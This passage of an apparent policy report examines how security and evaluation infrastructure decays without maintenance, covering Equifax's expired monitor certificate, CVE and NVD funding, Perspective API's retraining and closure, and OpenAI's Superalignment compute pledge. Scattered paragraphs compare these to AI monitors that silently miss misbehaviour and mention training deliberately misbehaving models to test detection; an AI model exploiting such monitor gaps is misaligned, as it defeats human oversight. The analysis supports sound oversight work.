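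That is about 19% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. This limit depends on the choice of formula, though security managers often quote it as a general rule. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed a case that meets the original assumptions and justifies spending 50%. With slightly looser assumptions, he got close to 100%.

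The model doesn't show whether Equifax's total security spending was too high or too low. Under the 37% rule, $83 million a year could be justified only if the company would expect to lose more than about $226 million a year without that spending. A credit bureau with no security might well lose that much. Showing that the spending was too low would also require knowing how much another dollar would have reduced the risk, which nobody has measured.

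More importantly for upkeep, the model covers a single period and a single decision, in which the company spends *z* and gets the protection that *z* buys. Suppose the company in the example spends the whole $750,000 on an inspection device whose certificate expires on the first day. The chance of a successful attack returns to 50%, and the company is worse off than if it had bought nothing, but its accounts still show $750,000 of security spending. Renewing the certificate would cost a few hundred dollars in staff time and restore $3 million of expected benefit. Real companies have several layers of defence, so the loss from one failed device would usually be smaller, but it still wouldn't show up in total security spending.

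### Spending before a breach and after one

Many companies increase their security spending only after an attack. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003) that this can be rational for part of the budget. A company doesn't know which of its systems attackers will target. If it waits, it can spend the money where a breach has shown a weakness, and it saves the money if no breach occurs.

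The argument holds only if the company notices the breach. Attackers spent more than two months in Equifax's databases because the tool that should have revealed them was not working. A company can reasonably postpone some defences, but if it postpones maintaining its monitors, it loses the information it is waiting for. AI companies can face similar delays. Anthropic found some failures in its test environments only months later, through a special review.

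Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson compared the two approaches across 2,386 American healthcare organisations in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014). They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which relates an organisation's characteristics to how soon an event such as a breach happens to it. Organisations that invested before a failure had lower failure rates afterwards than those that invested in response to one, and got more protection for their money. The advantage was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the early investment, so Kwon and Johnson inferred that voluntary investment is more effective.

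Healthcare organisations did not choose their approach at random. A hospital that buys protection early may also have better managers, who check that it works. The weaker result under outside pressure fits that explanation, since a regulator can more easily make a hospital buy a tool than maintain it.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), a larger study by Corey Angst and colleagues, supports this reading. It followed more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Security technology alone did not reduce breaches, contrary to what the researchers had expected. It helped more in hospitals they classed as substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, than in symbolic adopters, which own the tools but change little else. The researchers inferred these classes from traits such as a hospital's size, age and ownership and did not observe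 how staff used the tools, so this is indirect evidence about maintenance.

Some of what organisations spend after a breach goes on things other than security. Sung Choi and M. Eric Johnson found in *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) that breached hospitals spent 64% more on advertising than comparable hospitals in the year after a breach, and 79% more over two years. Advertising may be sensible for a hospital that is losing patients, but because total spending can include it, a rise in that total after an incident is a poor measure of repairs.

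### What security teams report about money, staff and alerts

Surveys show pressure on security budgets, though most are run by organisations that sell something to the people they survey. IANS Research, which sells advice to heads of security, and Artico Search, which recruits them, surveyed 587 security chiefs for their *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Report*. Budgets grew by an average of 4%, half the rate of the year before. Security's share of IT spending fell from 11.9% to 10.9%, and only 11% of respondents considered their teams adequately staffed. Equifax spent 12% of its IT budget on security in 2017, which is above the 2025 average, although the samples differ.

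Other surveys report similar shortages. ISC2, a membership body that sells professional certifications, surveyed about 16,000 security workers for its *2025 Cybersecurity Workforce Study*. A third said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams properly. Prophet Security, which sells AI software that investigates alerts, surveyed 282 security leaders for its *State of AI in Security Operations 2025*. They estimated that their teams never investigate about 40% of alerts, and 61% admitted ignoring an alert that later proved critical.

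These survey figures describe a different failure from Equifax's. A team with too many alerts can count the ones it has not read and use that number to argue for more staff. Equifax's device produced no alerts about the attackers' encrypted traffic, so there was nothing to count. The surveys may therefore understate how much goes unwatched, even though the companies that run them have an interest in making the problem look large.

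In a 2025 survey by CyberArk, which sells certificate-management software, 72% of 1,200 security leaders reported at least one outage caused by a certificate in the past year. An outage is a fault that somebody notices, so this figure would not include a monitor that failed by letting traffic through uninspected.

Renewing certificates is also becoming more work. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum life of a public website's certificate in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will reach 47 in 2029, so companies that renewed a certificate about once a year will have to renew it about eight times a year. Few companies can do that by hand for hundreds of certificates, so most will have to pay for automation and for someone to make sure it keeps working.

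### Was it a lack of money or a lack of an owner?

Equifax could afford the certificate renewal. The company had already paid for the device, and an administrator fixed it during routine checks, before any emergency money arrived. Equifax had $83 million a year for security but no one responsible for certificates, so a budget of $100 million could easily have produced the same result.

JPMorgan Chase had a comparable failure in 2014. The bank was spending about $250 million a year on computer security when attackers got in through a server that its staff had not upgraded to require a second form of login, according to *Neglected Server Provided Entry for JPMorgan Hackers* (2014) in the *New York Times*. The bank had made this upgrade on most of its other servers. Its chief executive had already said that the security budget would probably double within five years.

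However, an owner responsible for several hundred certificates needs time to list them, find out which systems use them and test each replacement. If a manager assigns the task to an engineer whose week is already full, the company will probably still miss renewals. Smith's total does not show whether Equifax had paid for that time. The company may have had enough money for security overall but too little for this job, which would make the failure partly one of budgeting.

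The evidence best supports unclear responsibility for the device as the direct cause of the lapse. It does not show that Equifax couldn't afford to maintain the device or that its security budget was unusually small. Equifax may plausibly have treated the device as a finished project and budgeted nothing for its upkeep, but neither Smith's testimony nor GAO's account confirms this.

A simple daily test could have exposed the fault even if nobody remembered the certificate's expiry date. A program sends a harmless imitation of an attack through the encrypted connection, and an engineer gets a warning if the device does not report it. At Equifax, the first warning would have come within a day of the expiry, months before the attackers arrived. The same test works for an AI monitor if it uses known examples of bad behaviour and someone keeps adding new ones. In both cases, the warning has to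 go to someone with the time and authority to act on it. At Equifax, the notice about the Struts flaw went to a mailing list that left out the people who needed it.

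## The CVE programme: a shared security catalogue run on an expiring contract

The flaw that let attackers into Equifax is listed as CVE-2017-5638 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. In April 2025 the catalogue came within hours of losing the funding that keeps it up to date. A related US government service, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds details to CVE's records. It stayed online throughout, but its analysts have been behind since February 2024.

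### What the catalogue does and who pays for it

CVE gives each flaw a single number, so that a software maker, a government agency and a company's security staff know they are discussing the same one. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared it to the library Dewey Decimal System. Hundreds of organisations, including software companies and national agencies, may assign the numbers. MITRE, an American non-profit, authorises these organisations and runs the central catalogue. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), many security tools draw on the records to help companies find and fix flaws in their own systems. Intelligence agencies also use the records.

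CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for the programme through a contract with MITRE that also covers some related work, such as a list of common types of programming error. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. KrebsOnSecurity found federal spending records showing an award of about $40 million for the previous year. The two figures probably cover different things.

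The catalogue needs constant upkeep because people keep finding security flaws. If MITRE stopped adding records, the old ones would still be accurate, but security teams would have to check many other places for new flaws. Matt Tait, an executive at the security company Corellium, told KrebsOnSecurity that the list would "rapidly fall out of date and stop being useful".

### One day's warning

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, wrote to CVE's board that the contract would expire the next day. He warned that a break in service would harm other vulnerability databases, security tools and the teams that respond to attacks. A board member recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately. MITRE said the website would stay up but that no new flaws would be added to the catalogue after 16 April.

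CISA at first confirmed that the contract would lapse and said it was working to limit the effects, according to a statement quoted by the security company ThreatDown. Late that night, it instead used an existing option in the contract to extend the work for 11 months, until 16 March 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* reported the agency's announcement the following morning.

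A few hours before that announcement, some of CVE's board members had launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they hoped would take over the programme. They had been planning it for a year because they thought a catalogue used worldwide should not depend on one government. CISA had signed the extension the night before the launch, so the launch probably did not cause it, but the public alarm over the letter may well have.

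Neither CISA nor MITRE explained at the time why the decision came so late. CISA was facing heavy cuts and had let several other contracts end, so it may have considered ending this one to save money. But people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been in doubt until the last minute, which suggests a habit of late renewal. Either way, the parties had already agreed the terms of the extension, and the programme nearly stopped because nobody had yet decided to use them.

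### From spare money to a protected budget

The extension postponed the end of funding to March 2026. In May 2025, board members agreed to send CISA questions about money and governance, according to CVE Board minutes (2025). The organisations that assign CVE numbers also named stable funding as a top concern.

The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 21 January 2026 record the answer that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month. At the same meeting a member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and MITRE's staff again said they could not provide it.

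CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that the two organisations had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that CVE used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now had money reserved for it. He was giving his understanding of the contract, which he had not read, but he had little reason to flatter CISA's arrangement because he had helped to set up a rival home for the programme. Another source called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't check when the money ends or how much of it goes on upkeep.

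A protected budget line keeps CISA from spending CVE's money on other projects, but it doesn't help if the whole department runs out of money. That happened in February 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security shut down. Contractors can often keep working through a shutdown with money an agency has already committed, and CSO Online reported on 9 March that the catalogue was still funded and operating.

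In September 2026 CISA promised to sustain CVE "into the foreseeable future" and published a plan to improve its data (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). An agency's promise is weaker than a law, and CISA's position is unsettled. The head of its vulnerability response announced her departure in October, after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

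Parts of the catalogue are in poor order despite secure funding. In November MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times, and blamed an old system it plans to retire in 2027 (Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). These errors mislead anyone measuring how quickly new flaws reach the catalogue. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, told Starks that a growing share of new records have a more serious defect. They do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form, so automated tools cannot match the flaw to a company's programs.

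### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the NVD since 2005. Software copies each new CVE record into the database within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of flaw, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment. Security staff use the details to decide what to fix first, and many of their tools depend on the product lists.

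The analysts generally kept up until 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

| Date | Flaws waiting for analysis |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The analysts' contract lapses and a backlog forms |
| Start of June 2024 | About 13,000 |
| End of September 2024 | Still growing, though NIST had promised to clear it by then |
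| End of 2025 | More than 27,000 |
| April 2026 | NIST moves all waiting flaws published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category |

The analysts are contractors, and NIST relied almost entirely on one company for them. NIST had reserved the contract for small businesses, and a larger firm bought the company in January 2021. By July 2022, NIST's managers knew that the company would not be eligible for renewal, and they had 19 months to find a replacement. They signed a new contract in May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

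At about the same time, CISA chose not to renew its funding of the NVD for 2024. It had paid nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's budget. The NIST manager in charge of the database was unwilling to ask for more money because of competing priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds only after enrichment had been at a near standstill for more than a month.

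NIST then set a target of clearing 13,000 old flaws in four months, which it could not meet. The analysts would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month, made up of 3,250 old ones and the new arrivals. They have never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the auditors estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300. NIST also gave the analysts other work, such as answering emails, and had no strategic plan for the database.

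NIST blames the NVD backlog on the growing number of flaws. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Its lawyers complained that the audit ignored the agency's legal duties and the rise in submissions that came with AI. In CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026), security practitioners defended NIST and pointed to its budget cuts.

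The lapsed contract explains the start of the backlog better than growth in submissions does, because enrichment almost stopped in a single month. But growth has since become the larger problem. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the catalogue passed 100,000 new flaws for the year by mid-November. In May the auditors had projected only that the year's total would pass 60,000. A full team analysing 5,300 flaws a month would complete about 64,000 a year. NIST would therefore have a backlog by now even if it had replaced its contractor on time, unless it had also hired more analysts or changed how they work.

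### What NIST changed

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It now gives priority to certain groups, including flaws in critical software and those that attackers are known to be using. It aims to enrich flaws known to be in use by attackers within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The auditors had tested 226 such flaws and found that NIST had missed a one-weekday standard for 34% of them. NIST also stopped routinely writing its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one. Other flaws still appear in the database, and users can request an analysis by email.

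This is sensible triage, because attackers exploit only a small minority of known flaws and severity scores are less exact than they look. When the inspector general's own specialists scored 69 flaws twice, with different people each time, they fully agreed on only eight. Minimising NIST's scoring work could free about $800,000 over two years.

Even so, moving old flaws into "Not Scheduled" shrank the official backlog without anyone analysing them. Users who need details on those flaws have to find them elsewhere or work them out themselves. NIST acknowledged that its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws. It is now developing automated methods, and in August it asked the public for advice on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

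### Why the deadline got a faster response

CISA dealt with the CVE deadline within a day of the warning. In April 2024, two months after the NVD contract lapsed, more than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary about the NVD's problem. Two years later NIST had still not cleared the backlog.

A funding cutoff is easier to notice than a backlog because it has a date and a plain consequence. Anyone who read MITRE's letter could understand that new records would stop on 16 April. Despite the backlog, the NVD's website worked, new flaws appeared on it within the hour, and about 300,000 people a month were still using it in 2026. Specialists could see that details were missing, but a senior official who opened the site would have seen a working service with recent entries.

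The size of a backlog can also be hard to find out. From at least March to July 2025, NIST's public dashboard showed inaccurate figures for how many flaws NIST had received and was analysing. At the end of that year, NIST had not published an update on the backlog for more than nine months. The auditors surveyed people who had signed the 2024 letter of complaint, and 90% of respondents were dissatisfied with how often NIST reported progress. The signatories are likely to be harsher than ordinary users.

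The remedies also differed. CISA could save CVE by using an option already in the contract. NIST had to find money, choose a company and train its staff, then spend months processing flaws faster than new ones arrived. Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, a series on vulnerability databases, calls the work a never-ending job that keeps taking more time, and names team size as one of the main limits. Noticing a backlog early helps little unless someone enlarges the team or reduces the work.

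The NVD had a funding deadline too, so the contrast between the two services is less clear than it first seems. A deadline gets a quick response only if people who care about the service hear of it in time. The NVD's managers knew long in advance when its contract would end, far earlier than the public knew about CVE's, but no letter leaked and the website stayed up, so the lapse caused little alarm until the unprocessed flaws had piled up.

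An AI company's monitoring could fail in both of these ways. If an outside supplier's contract to run a monitor is about to end, somebody will probably notice. If the monitor flags more records than its reviewers can read, the queue will grow as the NVD's did. Managers could shorten it by dropping whole classes of alert, which may be reasonable but reduces coverage. Both failures are easier to spot than the one at Equifax, where no queue built up.

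### Longer contracts, more funders or a new owner

A longer contract is the simplest remedy for a funding cliff. It gives the operator time to hire people and replace old systems, and it leaves fewer renewal dates for an official to forget. But MITRE's faulty timestamps and the federal systems described earlier show that upkeep can fall short even when funding is reliable. A long contract also makes it harder for the funder to leave a poor operator. It would work better with published performance measures. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told Starks that many of the measures CISA proposes for CVE could be calculated now, but that nobody publishes them.

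Congress could go further and write the programme into law. A measure planned for the annual defence bill would do this for CISA's role (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, and several CVE board members raised a similar concern in January. The concern is reasonable because the catalogue has to change as the software industry does. A law could avoid much of the problem by requiring the service and a minimum period of notice before funding ends, while leaving the technical rules to the people who run it.

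In principle, having several funders protects a service when one of them leaves. If ten organisations each pay a tenth of the budget, losing one leaves 90%. A tool with one funder can lose all its funding, as will happen when Google closes Perspective API.

The NVD shows how this can go wrong. It had two main sources of money, and when CISA stopped paying, NIST did not promptly replace the funds. In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme. The two agencies used the same contractor but did not coordinate, and the inspector general counted at least 21,000 cases in which both had done the same task on the same flaw. The duplication cost NIST about $200,000. In December 2024 CISA stopped listing affected products, the most time-consuming task, and left that work to NIST alone.

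This supports the objection that when several organisations pay, none of them may feel responsible for the result. But it is only one case, and the agencies apparently had no agreement about who would cover a shortfall. The work was duplicated because there were two operators, and several funders could avoid that by paying into a common fund for a single operator. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, lists better coordination between agencies among its main recommendations.

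A foundation could hold such a fund. But the CVE Foundation didn't say where its money would come from when it announced itself, and Allor said in March 2026 that the foundation was reconsidering its plans now that CISA's funding looked secure. CISA opposes handing the programme to a private body. SecurityWeek reported that it wants CVE to have accountable leadership, free of conflicts of interest and independent of software vendors. CISA is defending its own role, but a foundation that relied on software companies would have a conflict of interest, because the catalogue publicises faults in their products. Donors can also leave, so a foundation without reserves would risk sudden losses of funding too.

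Europe offers a partial alternative. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has launched a database that gathers public vulnerability information from many sources, and two researchers based in Europe, Alexandre Dulaunoy and Alexander Jäger, have introduced a decentralised numbering system called GCVE. These would help if CVE stopped, provided they could number new flaws themselves instead of just copying American records. While CVE is running, a second set of numbers brings back some of the confusion it was meant to end. ENISA still takes part in CVE, which suggests it wants a backup more than a replacement. VulnCheck created a cheaper backup by reserving blocks of CVE numbers to use if the programme faltered.

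The most promising arrangement is probably one operator with clear responsibility, several funders who pay into the same budget, and a duty on each of them to give notice before leaving. CVE's users had one day's notice. After NIST's old contract for the NVD lapsed, it took nine months to get a fully trained team, which suggests that a funder or contractor that plans to leave should say so at least a year ahead.

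## Perspective API: a free measuring tool that closes when its funder leaves

Google will switch off Perspective API on 31 December 2026, after offering it free for almost ten years. An API is a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. A website or researcher sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be toxic. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

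Newspapers and other publishers used Perspective to moderate readers' comments. AI researchers then adopted it to evaluate language models. They have a model continue thousands of opening phrases, send the results to Perspective, and typically count any text that scores above 0.5 as toxic. They came to rely on these scores without paying for the service or having any control over it.

### How a comment filter became a standard test

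Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. The lead author sorted them by hand:

| Role of Perspective in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other detectors of abusive text | 83 |
| A test of what language models write | 61 |
| A measure of online discussion in social science | 50 |
| A filter to remove toxic text from AI training data | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

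In 140 of these papers, researchers used Perspective as a measuring or filtering tool, so its errors could pass directly into their results. The true number of papers is probably higher, because the team could not obtain 57 papers it wanted to read. The breakdown by type of use is less certain than the total, because a language model that checked the sorting agreed with the lead author in only 80% of cases.

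Commercial use was far larger. Jigsaw reported in 2021 that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Its launch in 2017 was well timed, because Germany passed a law that year requiring online platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and researchers were becoming interested in detecting abuse automatically. Google's name also made the tool more credible.

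Two popular tests then made Perspective hard to avoid. RealToxicityPrompts (2020) is a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening phrase and a continuation, with Perspective scores for both. Stanford's HELM, a public comparison of language models, used some of these opening phrases and scored the models' answers with Perspective. Researchers who chose another tool could no longer compare their results with those from either test. Hartmann's group thinks this mattered more than accuracy. Perspective also did better than academic hate speech detectors in realistic tests, though all of them did poorly.

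### Retraining without version records

Perspective needed upkeep because people invent new slurs and coded insults, and Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service several times. It did not let users choose an older version or tell them which version had produced a score. It announced some changes in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts phrases, which had originally been scored before September 2020. The text had not changed, but about 10,000 phrases that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 newly counted as toxic. The researchers report a net fall of 49% in toxic phrases, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give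 a fall of 46%.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for a phrase about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the start of a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose sharply for several phrases with obscene compound words that the old version had missed. The retraining probably made Perspective more accurate, but it also made scores from different years impossible to compare. If a language model from 2023 scored lower than one from 2020, the newer model might have produced less toxic text, or the scoring might have become more lenient.

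HELM had this problem within about six months of its launch. It scored each language model when it added the model and kept that score. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 models. On HELM's main measure, the share of answers that are toxic, 13 models received new values and 24 changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' values changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a reader looking for one of the safest would not have been badly misled. The changes mattered most further down the table, where small differences in score separated many models.

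Retraining also affected research on making models less toxic. The paper that introduced one method, UDDIA, compared it with older methods using scores copied from a 2021 paper. UDDIA's score was the highest toxicity among 25 answers to the same phrase, averaged over many phrases. When Pozzobon's group rescored the same answers a few months after publication, this score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA looked worse against them than it had in the original paper.

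Some researchers rescored the models' answers but still used the old scores to sort the opening phrases into toxic and non-toxic groups. This made the models look less toxic than when both were rescored, probably because the old "toxic" group included thousands of harmless phrases, such as the one about arthropods, which rarely provoke a toxic answer.

Simple records would have prevented most of this confusion. Pozzobon's group recommends that the owner number each version and announce every update, and that researchers publish the date of each score. The organisers of a comparison such as HELM could also keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore them whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, they have to rescore every model.

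AI companies could make the same mistake with their monitors. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of an AI agent's actions in March and 1% in June, after engineers retuned it for a new model. The new agent may behave better, or the monitor may miss more. To find out which, the company can run the old and new versions of the monitor on the same sample of June's records and have people check the cases where the two versions disagree. It can do this only if it has kept the old version and recorded when it switched.

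### What the closure takes away

While Perspective is running, researchers can correct an old comparison by rescoring all the texts with the current version, as Pozzobon's group did. After 31 December, nobody will be able to do this, recheck a doubtful score from an earlier paper, or score a language model released in 2027 on the same scale as one from 2023.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Perspective gives no version number, so they recorded the time of each request. Researchers can test a new toxicity detector on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. But the archive has no scores for any other text, including anything a new language model writes. It also can't recover the versions from before 2026, which outsiders lost access to when Jigsaw replaced them.

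They also ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data. They argue that this would cost very little, though they give no estimate and acknowledge that Jigsaw may not own all the material. A university could then run a fixed copy of the models on its own computers indefinitely. The copy would become less useful for judging new slang, but researchers could still use it to check old results.

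Perspective's users had more warning than CVE's users, who had one day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* invited requests for help or extra capacity until February 2026, so it gave at least ten months' notice. That was long enough to build the archive, but no full replacement was ready by late August. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

### The case for retiring it

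Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective API because AI has improved, there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and its own mission is changing. Jigsaw doesn't mention cost in the notice, and Google could easily have afforded to continue, so this looks more like a change of priorities than a shortage of money.

Jigsaw's view of demand has some support. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion on the support site of the forum software Discourse, someone replying for the company says that customers now use a general AI feature, which reportedly does everything Perspective did and can follow each community's own rules. Another participant had found an AI model from Google inadequate and had no toxicity tool apart from Perspective. These are only two accounts, but they suggest that general models have replaced Perspective for many users but not all.

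Perspective also had serious faults. It processed only the first 501 characters of a text and did not take into account who was speaking or to whom. According to research that Hartmann's group cites, it gave an insult a score of 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi. In another study, it agreed poorly with people who had marked uncivil tweets by members of the US Congress. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of uncivil tweets a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.33 out of 1.

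Some AI developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. If the filter wrongly removed harmless text in a dialect, the new model had less chance to learn that dialect, and a test based on Perspective was unlikely to reveal the loss. Keeping the service open would have made this practice easier to continue.

These are good reasons to move to a better tool for moderating comments. A newspaper needs the best available judgement of today's comments and has little use for scores comparable with those from 2020. Researchers who study change over time do need comparable scores, even from a flawed tool, as long as its flaws stay the same. General AI services don't automatically provide that consistency. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, offers its model under a single "latest" label, and OpenAI may change the model behind it. Researchers who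 switch to it would again depend on one company, and their scores could again change without notice.

Retiring Perspective was therefore reasonable, but retiring it without releasing the model is harder to defend. Jigsaw could have stopped maintaining the tool and still let researchers preserve the model they had been using.

### Who would pay for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a replacement, including funding from several institutions, so that losing one would slow maintenance but not end the service. They consider ordinary research grants too short to sustain the service. Independent groups that evaluate AI models can have the same problem when they depend on project grants.

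The argument about grants is plausible, but the paper has no data on how long grants last or how often grant-funded tools fail. Perspective is a weak example of the problem because Google paid for it for almost a decade, longer than most research grants run, so a grant-funded version might have closed sooner. The case better supports the point about a single funder, because nobody else could keep the service going once Google decided to stop.

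The proposal also lacks a cost estimate. Hartmann's group says that the costs of computing, labelling and maintenance depend on the number of languages, the purpose of the tool and the institution that runs it, and that outsiders cannot estimate them credibly. That is a fair reason not to guess, but without an estimate a potential funder cannot tell whether the job needs a few engineers or a large organisation. Frequent checks in 18 languages would presumably cost much more than checks in one.

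The group did not build or test a successor either. It acknowledges that Perspective may look worse than its competitors partly because Jigsaw published more about its own tool. Other companies' closed systems could have similar faults that outsiders cannot examine.

The paper proposes that three academic associations set up a permanent working group, with its own funding, to organise a successor. It cites two existing tools, Dynabench and EleutherAI's evaluation harness, as partial models. Neither measures toxicity the way Perspective does.

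### Dynabench and the evaluation harness in 2026

Meta launched Dynabench in September 2020 to deal with AI tests that become too easy. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) explains that people try to write examples that fool an AI model, and these examples become a new, harder test. In 2022 Meta handed the platform to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks. According to MLCommons, Dynabench by then had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples.

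The handover kept Dynabench open, but its upkeep is still uncertain. MLCommons later put it in a working group with another project. The group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to support existing tests and add three a year. According to the page, in mid-2025 the group still hoped to develop a "sustainable funding model" and a way of managing Dynabench as a product. MLCommons updated Dynabench's code repository as recently as October 2025, but it is unclear how much work anyone has done on the platform in 2026.

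MLCommons' *Our Members* describes the consortium as community-funded, with more than 125 members. Academics, individuals and small start-ups join free, so larger organisations provide the membership fees, which MLCommons raised in June 2025. Losing one member would probably do the consortium little damage. But the fees support many projects, and Dynabench presumably has to compete with the others for money and staff, so it could decay even if the consortium survives for decades. Technology companies also help to pay for benchmarks that measure their own products, which fits poorly with Hartmann's requirement that a tool be independent of any commercial interest.

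The evaluation harness, a free program that runs language models through a large set of tests in a standard way, is clearly active. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, maintains it. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) records a release on 13 February 2026, and another followed on 11 May.

Each test in the harness has its own version number. Contributors are supposed to raise it whenever a change would make new results incompatible with old ones, and to record the date and the reason. The notes for the May release of *lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list a reading test that had been leaving out the question and a science test whose preparation step corrupted answers containing brackets. Anyone who had used these tests would need to know which of their scores to discard. Perspective users had no way to look this up, but harness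 users can, provided that the contributor remembered to change the number and that researchers report it.

Much of this upkeep comes from people who don't work for EleutherAI. The creators listed for the release include people at universities, IBM and the French AI company Mistral, and 26 people contributed for the first time. Companies and academics have a practical reason to repair a test they use, and the public code lets them do it. Perspective's users could only report a problem and wait for Jigsaw to fix it.

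This arrangement can also be fragile. One of the new contributors made 13 of the roughly 60 changes in the May release, including the repair to the reading test. If that person loses interest, someone else has to find the next faults. A maintainer, either salaried or a reliable volunteer, also has to keep checking outsiders' changes before accepting them.

EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators for all its research, including the harness. Its annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Its funders included the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. The public accounts do not show how much of the money went to the harness.

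EleutherAI's record suggests that grants can support a tool for several years if a lasting organisation uses them to continue the work. But the institute struggles to retain experienced people. Stella Biderman, who raises money for it, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away staff at three or four times their pay. If EleutherAI closed, other groups could copy the harness's code and keep running its existing tests, but they would have to find people to maintain it.

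## OpenAI's Superalignment team: a promised share of compute that did not arrive

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team leading that research. People close to the team said it never received anything near the promised amount. Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company divides its compute, so the case is useful even though many of the sources are anonymous and OpenAI disputes parts of their account.

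### A fifth of the compute, over four years

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the work of getting AI far more capable than any human to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team called Superalignment. They hoped to solve the main technical problems by July 2027.

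The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a lot of compute to scale up its work. The team would also develop ways for AI to help people judge other AI systems, and ways to search automatically for harmful behaviour. As a final check, the researchers would deliberately train badly behaved models and see whether their methods detected them. Such experiments need many chips because researchers have to train and run models repeatedly.

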